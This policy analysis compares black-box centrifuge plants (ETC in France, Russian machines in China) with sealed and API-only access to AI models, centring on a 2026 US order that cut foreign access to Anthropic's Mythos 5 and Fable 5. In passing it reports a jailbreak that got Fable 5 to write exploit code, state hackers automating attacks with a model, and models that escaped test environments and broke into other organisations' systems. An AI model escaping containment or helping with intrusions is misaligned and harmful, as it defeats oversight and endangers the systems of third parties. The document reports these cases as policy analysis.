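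France gave up little by making these promises. It already had nuclear weapons, had stopped producing material for them and had closed its military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. Remiller noted that the treaty's safeguards largely repeated obligations France had already accepted. A government that wanted to keep a military option open would have given up far more by accepting the same clauses.

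Jobs were also a consideration. About 1,100 people worked in the old plant, and Pintat reported that the new one would directly save 450 of their jobs. Dismantling the old plant could employ many of the others for some years.

### Georges Besse II in operation

The start of production slipped repeatedly. In 2004 the European Commission expected the plant to begin operating in 2007. A year later Pintat put the start in 2008, and in 2007 World Nuclear News reported that the first cascade would start in the first half of 2009. Orano, which took over the plant from Areva, now has about 15 years of operating records, so regular production probably began around 2011. Despite the delays, Areva had a working centrifuge plant within about eight years of signing the contracts.

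Areva planned to reach the full 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016. A large reactor needs 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, so the calculation is

7,500,000 ÷ 120,000 = 62.5 and 7,500,000 ÷ 100,000 = 75

A plant of this size can therefore fuel about 62 to 75 large reactors, slightly more than the French fleet in 2005. The French licence allowed up to 8.2 million SWU a year and enrichment up to 6%, well below the 20% limit in the side letter. The old diffusion plant had a nominal capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, so the planned replacement was about 30% smaller. Areva left room for a third production unit in case demand grew.

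Having only two main customers is a risk for ETC and for the countries that depend on it. Centrifuges last a long time, so a company that has filled its plant may order few machines for years. In 2004 ETC was preparing to supply Urenco's European expansion, the plant at Eunice, New Mexico, and the first stage of Georges Besse II at the same time. The European Commission expected ETC to have spare capacity once these projects were finished, and outside customers to appear within a reasonable time, but new projects still come mainly from ETC's parents. By 2011 both parents intended to use ETC's machines in American plants, according to the UK Government's text of the Paris Agreement. ETC is now getting new work from the current expansion at Eunice and Orano's project in Tennessee.

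A long gap between orders could weaken the protection in Article II(6), because the right to buy centrifuges is of little use if the only supplier has closed its factories or lost its experienced staff. Orano has some influence over this because it owns half of ETC and can support investment there even when it needs no centrifuges itself.

Georges Besse II is now France's only enrichment plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). It also supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. This military use appears compatible with the Treaty of Cardiff, because neither Article IV, which forbids weapons-grade uranium for explosives, nor the side letter, which limits enrichment to below 20%, forbids fuel for warships. The Washington Agreement, by contrast, restricts the New Mexico plant,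 which uses the same machines, to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes".

Britain has even more freedom. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce fuel for defence reactors. British submarines use weapons-grade uranium. France has promised not to produce such uranium for weapons, and the side letter bars it from producing any at all. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, found no corresponding limit on Britain in the Treaty of Cardiff. It concluded that Britain's most practical route was a separate military plant equipped with ETC's centrifuges.

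Article II(6) would not protect supply to such a plant, because it covers only the enrichment operations of Urenco and Areva. The panel found that neither government committee has explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member of the treaty. But France, Germany or the Netherlands could obstruct the sale by instructing its representatives in ETC's corporate structure to vote against it. France may therefore be able to block Britain from using a machine that British engineers helped to develop.

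The panel thought France was extremely unlikely to use that veto, given its own use of ETC's machines for naval fuel. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate with the British request and that the Netherlands regarded the British programme as a contribution to allied security. When the panel published its analysis in July 2026, Germany had not stated its position publicly.

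## Russian centrifuges in China

Russia has also supplied centrifuges while keeping their design secret, and China started up four plants with them between 1997 and 2013. China was trying to build its own centrifuges too. It had researched them since 1958, and in 2010 it began enriching uranium commercially with Chinese machines. Russian machines now provide about a tenth of its capacity. China is therefore the best available test of whether a host can learn to make a machine it is not allowed to open, although much less is public about Russia's terms than about Urenco's.

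### Why Russia sold and China bought

Russia sold centrifuges to China because it needed money. In the early 1990s its enrichment plants were running at little more than half their capacity. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, attributed the centrifuge exports to the "financial crunch and desperation" of Minatom, the atomic energy ministry. By 1995 the price of the first plant was about $150 million, or $300 per SWU of annual capacity. In the same package, China agreed to buy Russian reactors and some Russian fuel for a French-built power station.

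China already had nuclear weapons, so the sale caused little alarm abroad. Minatom also hoped to sell centrifuge technology to Iran. On a visit to Tehran in January 1995, its minister recorded a plan to negotiate. The Russian government dropped that project under American pressure.

China needed a cheaper process than gaseous diffusion. Its diffusion plant at Lanzhou produced about 300,000 SWU a year, roughly what the country's first three power reactors used. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has written the fullest public account of what China did next, drawing on satellite images, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese nuclear experts. *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015) reports that China built a centrifuge pilot plant at Hanzhong in the mid-1980s, but that it did not work well. In the early 1990s China decided to replace it with Russian machines.

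### The four Russian-supplied plants

The Russian and Chinese governments signed their first agreement on 18 December 1992, and a contract for a plant at Hanzhong followed in March 1993. In November 1994 Minatom started up a small cascade to train Chinese workers. A protocol of December 1996 added a plant at Lanzhou, and an agreement of May 2008 added another at Hanzhong.

| Plant | Agreement | Capacity, SWU a year | Start of operation | Russian centrifuge generation |
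|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzhong 1 | 1992 | 200,000 | February 1997 | Sixth |
| Hanzhong 2 | 1992 | 300,000 | January 1999 | Sixth |
| Lanzhou 1 | 1996 | 500,000 | July 2001 | Sixth |
| Hanzhong 3 | 2008 | 500,000 | Trials in 2011, normal operation in 2013 | Seventh and eighth |

The starting dates and centrifuge generations come from Zhang. Some of the dates differ by a few months in other accounts, and Bukharin thought the older plants might contain fifth-generation machines.

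A sixth-generation Russian centrifuge is less than a metre tall and does about 2.5 SWU a year, roughly a fortieth of what Urenco's best machines were approaching in 2004. It is "subcritical", meaning its rotor is short enough to run below its first natural bending frequency. A "supercritical" machine has a longer rotor that must pass through at least one of these frequencies without breaking. Soviet planners chose the subcritical type because their factories were good at mass-producing simple, reliable parts. Russian plants make up for the low output by stacking the machines, usually three or four layers high. If each machine does 2.5 SWU a year, the first three plants in China would hold about 400,000 of them.

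Subsidiaries of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) run all four plants. Accounts differ on who built them. Nuclear Engineering International described Hanzhong as a turnkey project, in which the supplier hands over a finished plant. Zhang, citing CNNC experts, wrote that the Russian side supplied the centrifuges and technical help, while the Chinese side handled construction. If so, Chinese engineers were learning to build centrifuge plants from the start.

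Like Urenco's governments, Russia attached a peaceful-use obligation to its centrifuges. A 1996 agreement between Russia and China bars the use of exported nuclear items for weapons or "any military purposes", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program*. China offered the first three plants for international inspection, and the IAEA chose the two at Hanzhong because it could not afford to inspect all three. Inspection was difficult because the pipework in a Russian plant is so flexible that an operator could route gas around a monitoring instrument. The IAEA, Russia and China therefore worked out an approach that included visual checks and surface samples inside the cascade halls.

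### How Russia kept the machines closed

A 2005 *NuclearFuel* article, reprinted by Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire", gives the plainest description of the secrecy. It calls the Chinese plants black boxes. According to the article, Chinese organisations had no access to design information and saw no components during operation, removal or manufacture. The article does not mention installation or explain how Russia enforced these rules over hundreds of thousands of small machines.

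Bukharin reported that Minatom and its Chinese counterpart signed an agreement covering confidential information and the protection of equipment. Russia shrouded some sensitive equipment, but not the centrifuges. This is compatible with the newsletter's account, since a centrifuge's casing already hides the rotor. But the plant's workers could presumably see how big the machines were, how Russia stacked them and how pipes connected them.

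Russia also protected itself by selling old designs. Victor Mikhailov, then the atomic energy minister, said the technology was 15 years old and that Russia's own plants would have machines with 1.5 to 2 times the capacity by 2000. His successor, Yevgeny Adamov, made the same point in Beijing in June 1998 and added that the machines were still "better than anything in the USA". So even if China had copied the machines perfectly, it would still have been well behind Russia.

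That margin had shrunk by the fourth plant. Russia had used eighth-generation centrifuges at home only since 2003, and it began sending some to China in 2009. It may have had to offer better machines by then, because China was already building a plant with its own centrifuges. The director of Tenex, Russia's nuclear exporter, said that the Russians had worked out the new plant's design "together with our Chinese comrades". Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear proliferation, quoted the remark in Arms Control Wonk's *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (2013). The director was paying a compliment on an official tour, but the remark suggests that the Chinese were doing more than operating the plants.

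### China's own centrifuges

CNNC produced its first centrifuge in 2002, a year after the third Russian plant opened. Development sped up from 2004, when the government committed to many more reactors. A small pilot plant near Emeishan, in Sichuan province, has operated since 2007, according to Zhang (2026). The first commercial plant, a demonstration project next to the Russian one at Lanzhou, started up on 12 July 2010 with a capacity of about 500,000 SWU a year.

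In 2013 CNNC announced that it had "fully grasped" centrifuge technology, according to World Nuclear News' *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge*. In March 2018 it completed a demonstration plant for second-generation centrifuges. Zhang estimates that these are about 40% more efficient than the first Chinese ones.

| Year | Russian-supplied, million SWU a year | Chinese, million SWU a year |
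|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.0 | None |
| 2010 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| End of 2026 (expected) | 1.5 | 13.9 |

The table leaves out the small pilot plant near Emeishan and an older plant at Jinkouhe that Zhang considers military or dual-use. It includes the large plant at Emeishan, which accounts for about 5.4 million SWU of the latest total. China publishes no figures, so the numbers are Zhang's estimates. The figures for Chinese machines in the last two rows are his totals minus the Russian capacity. *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (Zhang, 2026) gives the latest total, 15.4 million SWU a year. *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026), published a month earlier, gave 14.4 million, with a smaller figure for Emeishan.

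Russia lost a customer as a result. Adamov had promised in 1998 to build "as many uranium enrichment plants in China as the Chinese want", but China wanted only one more after the three already agreed. Talks over its size delayed the deal by more than a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia and China deal on uranium, enrichment and power*. China has since become an exporter, selling about 17 million SWU abroad between 2010 and 2025, though it imported about three times as much.

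The Russian ban on military use also appears not to cover China's own centrifuges. Zhang suspects that the large plant at Emeishan, which has only Chinese centrifuges and which the civilian regulator does not oversee, is making highly enriched uranium for new warheads. His evidence is circumstantial. China has more enrichment capacity than its reactors need, and it expanded that capacity while its arsenal was growing. If he is right, China's own centrifuges allowed it to do what it had promised not to do with the Russian ones.

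### Research, learning or copying

CNNC attributes its centrifuge to its own research. China Daily's *CNNC updates uranium enrichment centrifuge for commercial use* (2018) repeated the company's claim to "completely independent intellectual property rights" in the second generation. China made centrifuges a priority in the mid-1970s, and by Lewis's account it developed a supercritical machine in 1981 from material published abroad. The pilot plant at Hanzhong apparently also used supercritical machines. By the time the Russian centrifuges arrived, China already had engineers who understood the physics and had seen one of their own plants fail.

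Some of that early knowledge may have come from Urenco through A. Q. Khan, who claimed to have helped China set up a centrifuge plant near Hanzhong in the early 1980s. Zhang could not tell whether Khan had contributed much to the pilot plant, and Lewis was not sure the claim was true. Any help Khan gave was not enough, since the pilot plant disappointed its builders.

However, research alone does not easily explain the timing, because more than forty years of work produced no machine fit for commercial use until China had been running Russian plants for several years. Zhang concluded that the Chinese design was "likely based on" Russian technology, and that CNNC had begun to "localize" the imported technology as it arrived. This is an informed judgement, but he did not identify any shared component or explain how Chinese engineers had learned what was inside the casing. Ownership of the intellectual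 property does not show whether the design was independent either, because a company can own a design it developed after studying someone else's.

The efficiency of the Chinese plants might show whether the machine is a copy. Nobody outside the programme can measure a single centrifuge, so analysts divide a plant's estimated capacity by its floor area. In 2013 Lewis calculated 13 to 14 SWU per square metre for the Chinese plants and about 20 for the first three Russian ones. In 2015 Zhang calculated about 28 for the Chinese plants. They disagreed mainly about the plants' capacity. Lewis assumed that two halls at Lanzhou shared a capacity of 500,000 SWU, while Zhang concluded that they were separate plants with 500,000 each. Zhang also put the first Chinese plant at Hanzhong at 1.2 million SWU, nearly five times Lewis's tentative figure, because Chinese experts had told him that its stacks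 had twice as many layers.

If Zhang's figure is right and the stacks are equally high, the Chinese machine does about 40% more work than the sixth-generation centrifuge that Russia had supplied, so it would be more than a plain copy. It could not have been a copy of the better machines in the fourth plant, because those began to arrive in 2009, after China had approved construction of its own demonstration plant in July 2008.

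But Zhang assumed that the centrifuges were stacked three layers high in both cases. Four layers of an exact copy would produce 20 × 4/3 ≈ 27 SWU per square metre, almost the same as his figure for the Chinese plants, and a satellite image of the roof cannot show whether the Chinese machines are better or stacked higher. CNNC's experts told him that their machines were better than the first Russian ones, but some Western specialists doubted this.

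There is one sign that someone tried to get the design by other means. Bukharin reported that in 2000 the Russian security service arrested a Chinese national who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers in the Urals. He did not say who had sent the buyer or whether anyone had succeeded before. The arrest suggests that at least one interested party had not learned everything it wanted to know from running the plants. Like the theft from Urenco, the case involved the supplier's own workforce.

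The argument that China learned from the Russian plants is strongest for everything outside the centrifuge casing. Chinese staff trained on a Russian cascade, may have built the Russian plants, and ran them for 13 years before the first commercial Chinese plant opened. They learned to feed the cascades, commission a hall and keep very many machines running. The Russian plants also showed that a commercial plant could work with small, simple centrifuges, which was useful to China because it had struggled with supercritical ones. If China did adopt the short Russian rotor, it could have got the idea from the size of the casing.

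The public evidence does not show how Chinese engineers obtained the details of the rotor. They may have worked them out themselves, opened a machine against the rules or bought documents from Russian workers. The first is plausible given their experience, and nothing public rules out the other two.

### Whether secrecy delayed China

The closed machines may have delayed China's development of its own centrifuge, but they did not prevent it. With full drawings and Russian instructors, CNNC would probably have needed less than the 17 years that passed between the first contract and the first Chinese commercial plant. Some of that time passed because China had little urgent need for its own centrifuge until its reactor programme grew. The first three Russian plants supplied 1 million SWU a year, about as much as the reactors China planned in the 1990s would need.

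It is harder to say what China would have done without the Russian plants. It would not have gained experience running them, but it would have had a stronger reason to repair its own pilot project. The purchase may therefore have slowed Chinese research in the 1990s and helped it later.

China was also an unusually capable host, with weapons experience, a large domestic market and a government willing to pay for self-sufficiency. Bukharin mentions no promise by China in the agreements not to develop a rival machine, whereas France agreed in the Treaty of Cardiff to offer any commercial centrifuge project to ETC first. A country without these advantages could run a closed plant for decades and still be unable to make a rotor.

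China's success has also weakened the leverage that a supplier normally has from selling replacement machines, because China can install its own when the Russian ones wear out. Russia expected its own sixth-generation centrifuges to last about 30 years, an age that the first plant at Hanzhong will reach in 2027.

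## Europe's access to Anthropic's cyber models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off the same evening. The order lasted 18 days, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get the more sensitive model until September. European users did not have the weights, so they could not run the models after the service stopped, whereas China could have kept its Russian centrifuges running through a quarrel with Moscow.

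### The offer to ENISA

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The first group included no EU-based bodies, and Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reported fears that this would leave Europe exposed. The only non-US member was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

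After several meetings with the European Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). Info.sk reported that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return. DigitalToday reported that Anthropic had told the EU it needed US government approval to provide Mythos, and that the EU had stepped up its talks with Washington as a result. The US government therefore had a say in European access before it issued any order.

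On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relayed a list that included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that each organisation had to meet security conditions before it got access, and promised no minimum period of service.

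Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wrote in *Access is Not Safety*, a post published by Uppsala University in August, that ENISA and NATO received Claude Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. The model cannot have been Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it until 9 June, and the 2 June announcement concerned the earlier Mythos Preview. The post is probably wrong about ENISA too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access, but ENISA had said the day before that it was still negotiating, and later reports describe an invitation that Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic's announcements do not show how many of the other European organisations had met the security conditions by 12 June.

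### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this covered the company's foreign employees too. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026), the requirement applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it. Anthropic could not check users'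 nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The letter arrived at 11.21 pm Brussels time, and customers there had no useful warning. Outlook Business reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

The order did not name Mythos Preview. Two American firms in Glasswing, Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to it, yet Anthropic told ENISA that same Friday that the agency would no longer be joining Glasswing. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was deciding organisation by organisation, on criteria it did not explain. Anthropic may have read the order cautiously because of the threatened penalties, but excluding ENISA was at least partly its own decision. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* pointed out how much discretion this left to a private firm.

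| User | Before the order | During the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European customers of Fable 5 | Access from 9 June | No access | Access again from 1 July |
| Selected American organisations | Mythos 5 for some Glasswing partners | No Mythos 5 until 26 June | Mythos 5 |
| Cisco and Dragos | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Not covered by the order |
| ENISA | An offer, with terms unsettled | No offer | Mythos 5 in September |

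### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The section he cited concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave a factual basis for the government's finding of risk, but it knew of no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

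A more basic problem is that Anthropic did not send anyone the model, and Fable users never see its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined this for foreigners inside the United States. Under the regulations, giving them technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology or its source code to them. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

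The government's best reply is that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this to recovering source code from a finished program, which engineers can sometimes do with much effort. The regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export, so distillation probably should not count as one either.

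The agreements on the New Mexico plant have separate rules for the centrifuge design and the enriched uranium, but the June order put use of the model under the same licence requirement as a transfer of the model itself. A country could therefore lose access under export law even if it had never asked for the weights.

Four members of Congress from both parties challenged the order on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had followed the required consultation process, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what would have to happen before he lifted the controls. Five days later a customer with employees in Canada sued. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week after that, without resolving the question of its authority.

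### The case for the restriction

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

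That fear was reasonable. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Officials did not yet know how far the jailbreak reached, and they could restore access later but could not undo a foreign intelligence service's discovery of a vulnerability.

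The evidence for this particular jailbreak was weaker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests are accurate, China already had everything the order denied it in this instance.

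The argument also applies poorly to ENISA. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards matters when anyone can open an account, but Mythos 5 was for vetted defenders who were supposed to use it for security work. Keeping it from ENISA would make sense if officials thought the agency might misuse the model or let someone else gain access, but the published reasons include no such concern.

### What Washington obtained and what Europe got back

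On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reported that the permission covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a German engineer at an American company on the list could use the model, but ENISA could not.

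The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new automated filter. By Anthropic's figures, the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick had publicly said the two sides spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. European customers got the more restrictive product and had no part in negotiating its terms.

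Lifting the order did not restore foreign access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its international partners, and ENISA did not get the model until September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributed the delay both to the American restrictions and to months of argument over the type and scope of access. This does not establish how much sooner ENISA would have had the model without the order.

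Even then the agency did not receive the latest version, Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed source in the same report, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. Russia similarly sold China older centrifuges, but unlike Russia, a model supplier can later withdraw the older version too.

Europe mainly lost time. Fable customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the EU had obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. By September ENISA was testing OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). European organisations also benefited whenever an American partner fixed software they both used. But flaws in software used mainly in Europe could have gone unexamined for longer. Anthropic had predicted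 in early June that other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, a three-month delay used up between a quarter and a half of the defenders' head start.

### What the excluded users could do

Only Anthropic could apply for the licences. A European user could press Anthropic to apply, ask its own government to lobby Washington, or go to an American court. The European Commission took the matter to the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observed that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than with the company that made it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside the G7 summit at Evian. RUSI found the summit's discussions with the AI companies inconclusive.

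Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, apologised to its customers and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law, but it complied. The case therefore offers little evidence of how a supplier would behave if it wanted to cut off a partner itself. Unlike members of a joint project, the customers had not helped to pay for the model's training, and they had no treaty right to notice, consultation or arbitration. Members of a joint project could demand such rights before contributing, but the rights would do little to protect them unless they also bound the government with authority over the servers.

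### Access deals or a shared model

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised Washington's repeated changes of course and noted that the ban had applied to cyber defenders from partner countries. RUSI accepted that developers might reasonably give some users more access than others, but wanted published criteria and some recourse for those left out. It also warned that unreliable access could push governments towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Many of these are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national programme already builds on. A government with its own copy would not lose access under an order like Lutnick's, though it may have to accept a less capable model.

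In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) described the harm to allies as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic decision. He would still prefer that allies negotiate secure access to American models, after making themselves so useful to the American industry that cutting them off would hurt that industry. However, he doubts that economic interest reliably restrains the current administration. If it does not, and if the best models give a decisive advantage, he thinks allies would need to build their own.

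Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million advanced chips and their data centres, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. He concedes that the computing figures could be well off. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees, and he expects Washington to tempt individual members away with better terms. Members would therefore commit most of their money and computing power in a form they could not take back if they left. Other countries could buy guaranteed access without full votes. Their position would resemble ENISA's, except that they would have paid for access and a coalition of governments would have promised it to them.

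Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more hopeful about a shared model and have a different reason for wanting one. They argue that access would give Europe no say over how developers train and test their systems, and cite the incidents disclosed in July, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A partnership of mid-sized economies could make those decisions itself. It could start small and train a model across data centres in several countries, so it would not need to find enough electricity at one site. They acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques for training across sites at the scale of the largest models.

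They also expect a partnership to guarantee its members access to its own models. Whether it can depends on where the finished model runs. Lutnick could stop Anthropic because the company was subject to American law, and a member state that hosted the partnership's only servers would have the same power over the other members. Training the model in several countries would not change this unless more than one of them also kept a complete copy of the weights.

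## What centrifuges and AI models have in common and where they differ

The three levels of access to enrichment have rough counterparts in a joint AI project. Buying enrichment resembles API-only access, since the supplier keeps the equipment and delivers only the product. A black-box plant resembles sealed deployment, since the equipment is on the host's territory but closed to the host. Holding the centrifuge design resembles holding both a model's weights and the methods used to train it.

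The last comparison is the loosest. A country can learn from a centrifuge design how to build the machines, but it must build them before it can enrich anything with them. Model weights can be used as soon as they are loaded onto suitable computers, but they do not show how to train a better model. A member with the weights but not the training methods would have the equivalent of a plant it could duplicate at will but not replace with a better one, which has no nuclear counterpart.

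On this comparison, Urenco's black-box plant in New Mexico and Orano's in France are a closer precedent for sealed deployment than for an API. The nuclear precedent for an API is the ordinary enrichment contract. But the comparison is based only on where the equipment is and who may open it, and a sealed model can still behave very differently from a sealed centrifuge.

| Property | Black-box plant | Sealed deployment | API-only access |
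|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A host that opens a machine must still learn to make it | A host that breaks the seal has a working model | The user has nothing to open |
| Cut-off | The machines keep running | Depends on who controls the decryption key | The service stops at once |
| Leakage through use | The product reveals little about the machine | The answers permit distillation, perhaps unseen | The answers permit distillation, but the supplier can watch for it |
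| Oversight | Inspectors check the plant | The supplier sees only what the system reports | The supplier can read and refuse requests |
| Ageing | The machines serve for decades | The model falls behind without updates | The supplier can change the model at any time |

### How sealed deployment works

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer could copy them then. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by hiding the weights even from the machine's owner. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from the research organisation RAND, the security company Irregular and others, describes the main components. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains how the decryption key reaches the machine. A typical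 system works as follows.

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file to the host, who cannot use it without the key.
2. The host's server sets up a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that the server's other software and its administrators should be unable to read.
3. The processor signs a record that identifies the chip and the software running in the isolated area. The server sends this record to a key service for checking, a procedure called remote attestation.
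4. If the record matches an approved configuration, the key service releases the key to the isolated area.
5. The model runs there. Users' requests arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

The host also faces a risk. NVIDIA points out that a data centre's owner cannot assume a supplier's software is harmless, because it may contain malicious code or try to break into the rest of the system. A ministry with a sealed model would be giving its documents to software it is not allowed to inspect. A centrifuge operator faces less risk of this kind, because centrifuges do not process its documents.

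Sealed deployment is already a commercial product. In 2025 TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Google's Gemini would be the first leading proprietary model customers could run on their own premises. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models at the time. Google Cloud sells the system in a connected version and an "air-gapped" one, which has no link to outside networks. According to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*, early users included three Singaporean government bodies.

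In April 2026 the American company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on customers' premises too. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the hardware belonged to Cirrascale or the customer. "It is completely outside of Google," he said in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. Physically, this is very close to a black-box plant, but the customers are buying a commercial product. They have not helped pay for the model's training or gained a say in its development.

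### Copying and the strength of the seal

A government that opened a Urenco centrifuge would still have to find the right materials, learn to make the parts precisely and build thousands of copies. Even with stolen drawings, Pakistan relied on foreign parts for decades.

Weights need no factory. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the size of a large model's files in the range of terabytes and calls copying them trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. For a file of two terabytes and a connection of ten gigabits per second, the calculation is

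(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

Transferring a stolen copy of the model takes about 27 minutes. The thief still needs advanced chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. The original model also stays in place, whereas an inspector might notice a missing centrifuge.

Theft would also remove the supplier's control over how people use the model. Gekker and colleagues noted that training a model on a few more examples can remove many of its safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. Tricking a sealed model into giving a forbidden answer is less serious, because it does not produce an unrestricted copy that others can run.

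The model's security therefore depends entirely on the seal, and hardware makers did not design today's seals to keep out a state that owns the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, explains that they moved towards protection that barely slows the computer, even when this meant giving up resistance to physical attack. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. That is reasonable for a bank renting computers from Microsoft, but in a sealed deployment abroad, the supplier would have to trust the host to guard the hardware against the host's own intelligence service.

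Other researchers reach the same conclusion. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that an attacker with physical access can recover unencrypted weights even from chips that support confidential computing. The paper also proposes an additional defence, which gives its authors a reason to emphasise the gap. Gekker and colleagues write that the existing protections "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". They say that even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Irregular sells security testing and could profit from such warnings, as the paper discloses, although RAND also had independent reviewers check the paper. This evidence concerns what a capable attacker could do, not a known case of a government breaking into a sealed model.

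Gekker and colleagues proposed a stronger device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, with no general-purpose software and only a narrow channel for requests and answers. It could detect an intrusion and erase its secrets. They cited estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing enclosures that could resist attack by a leading state, and thought the complete module was probably several years from production.

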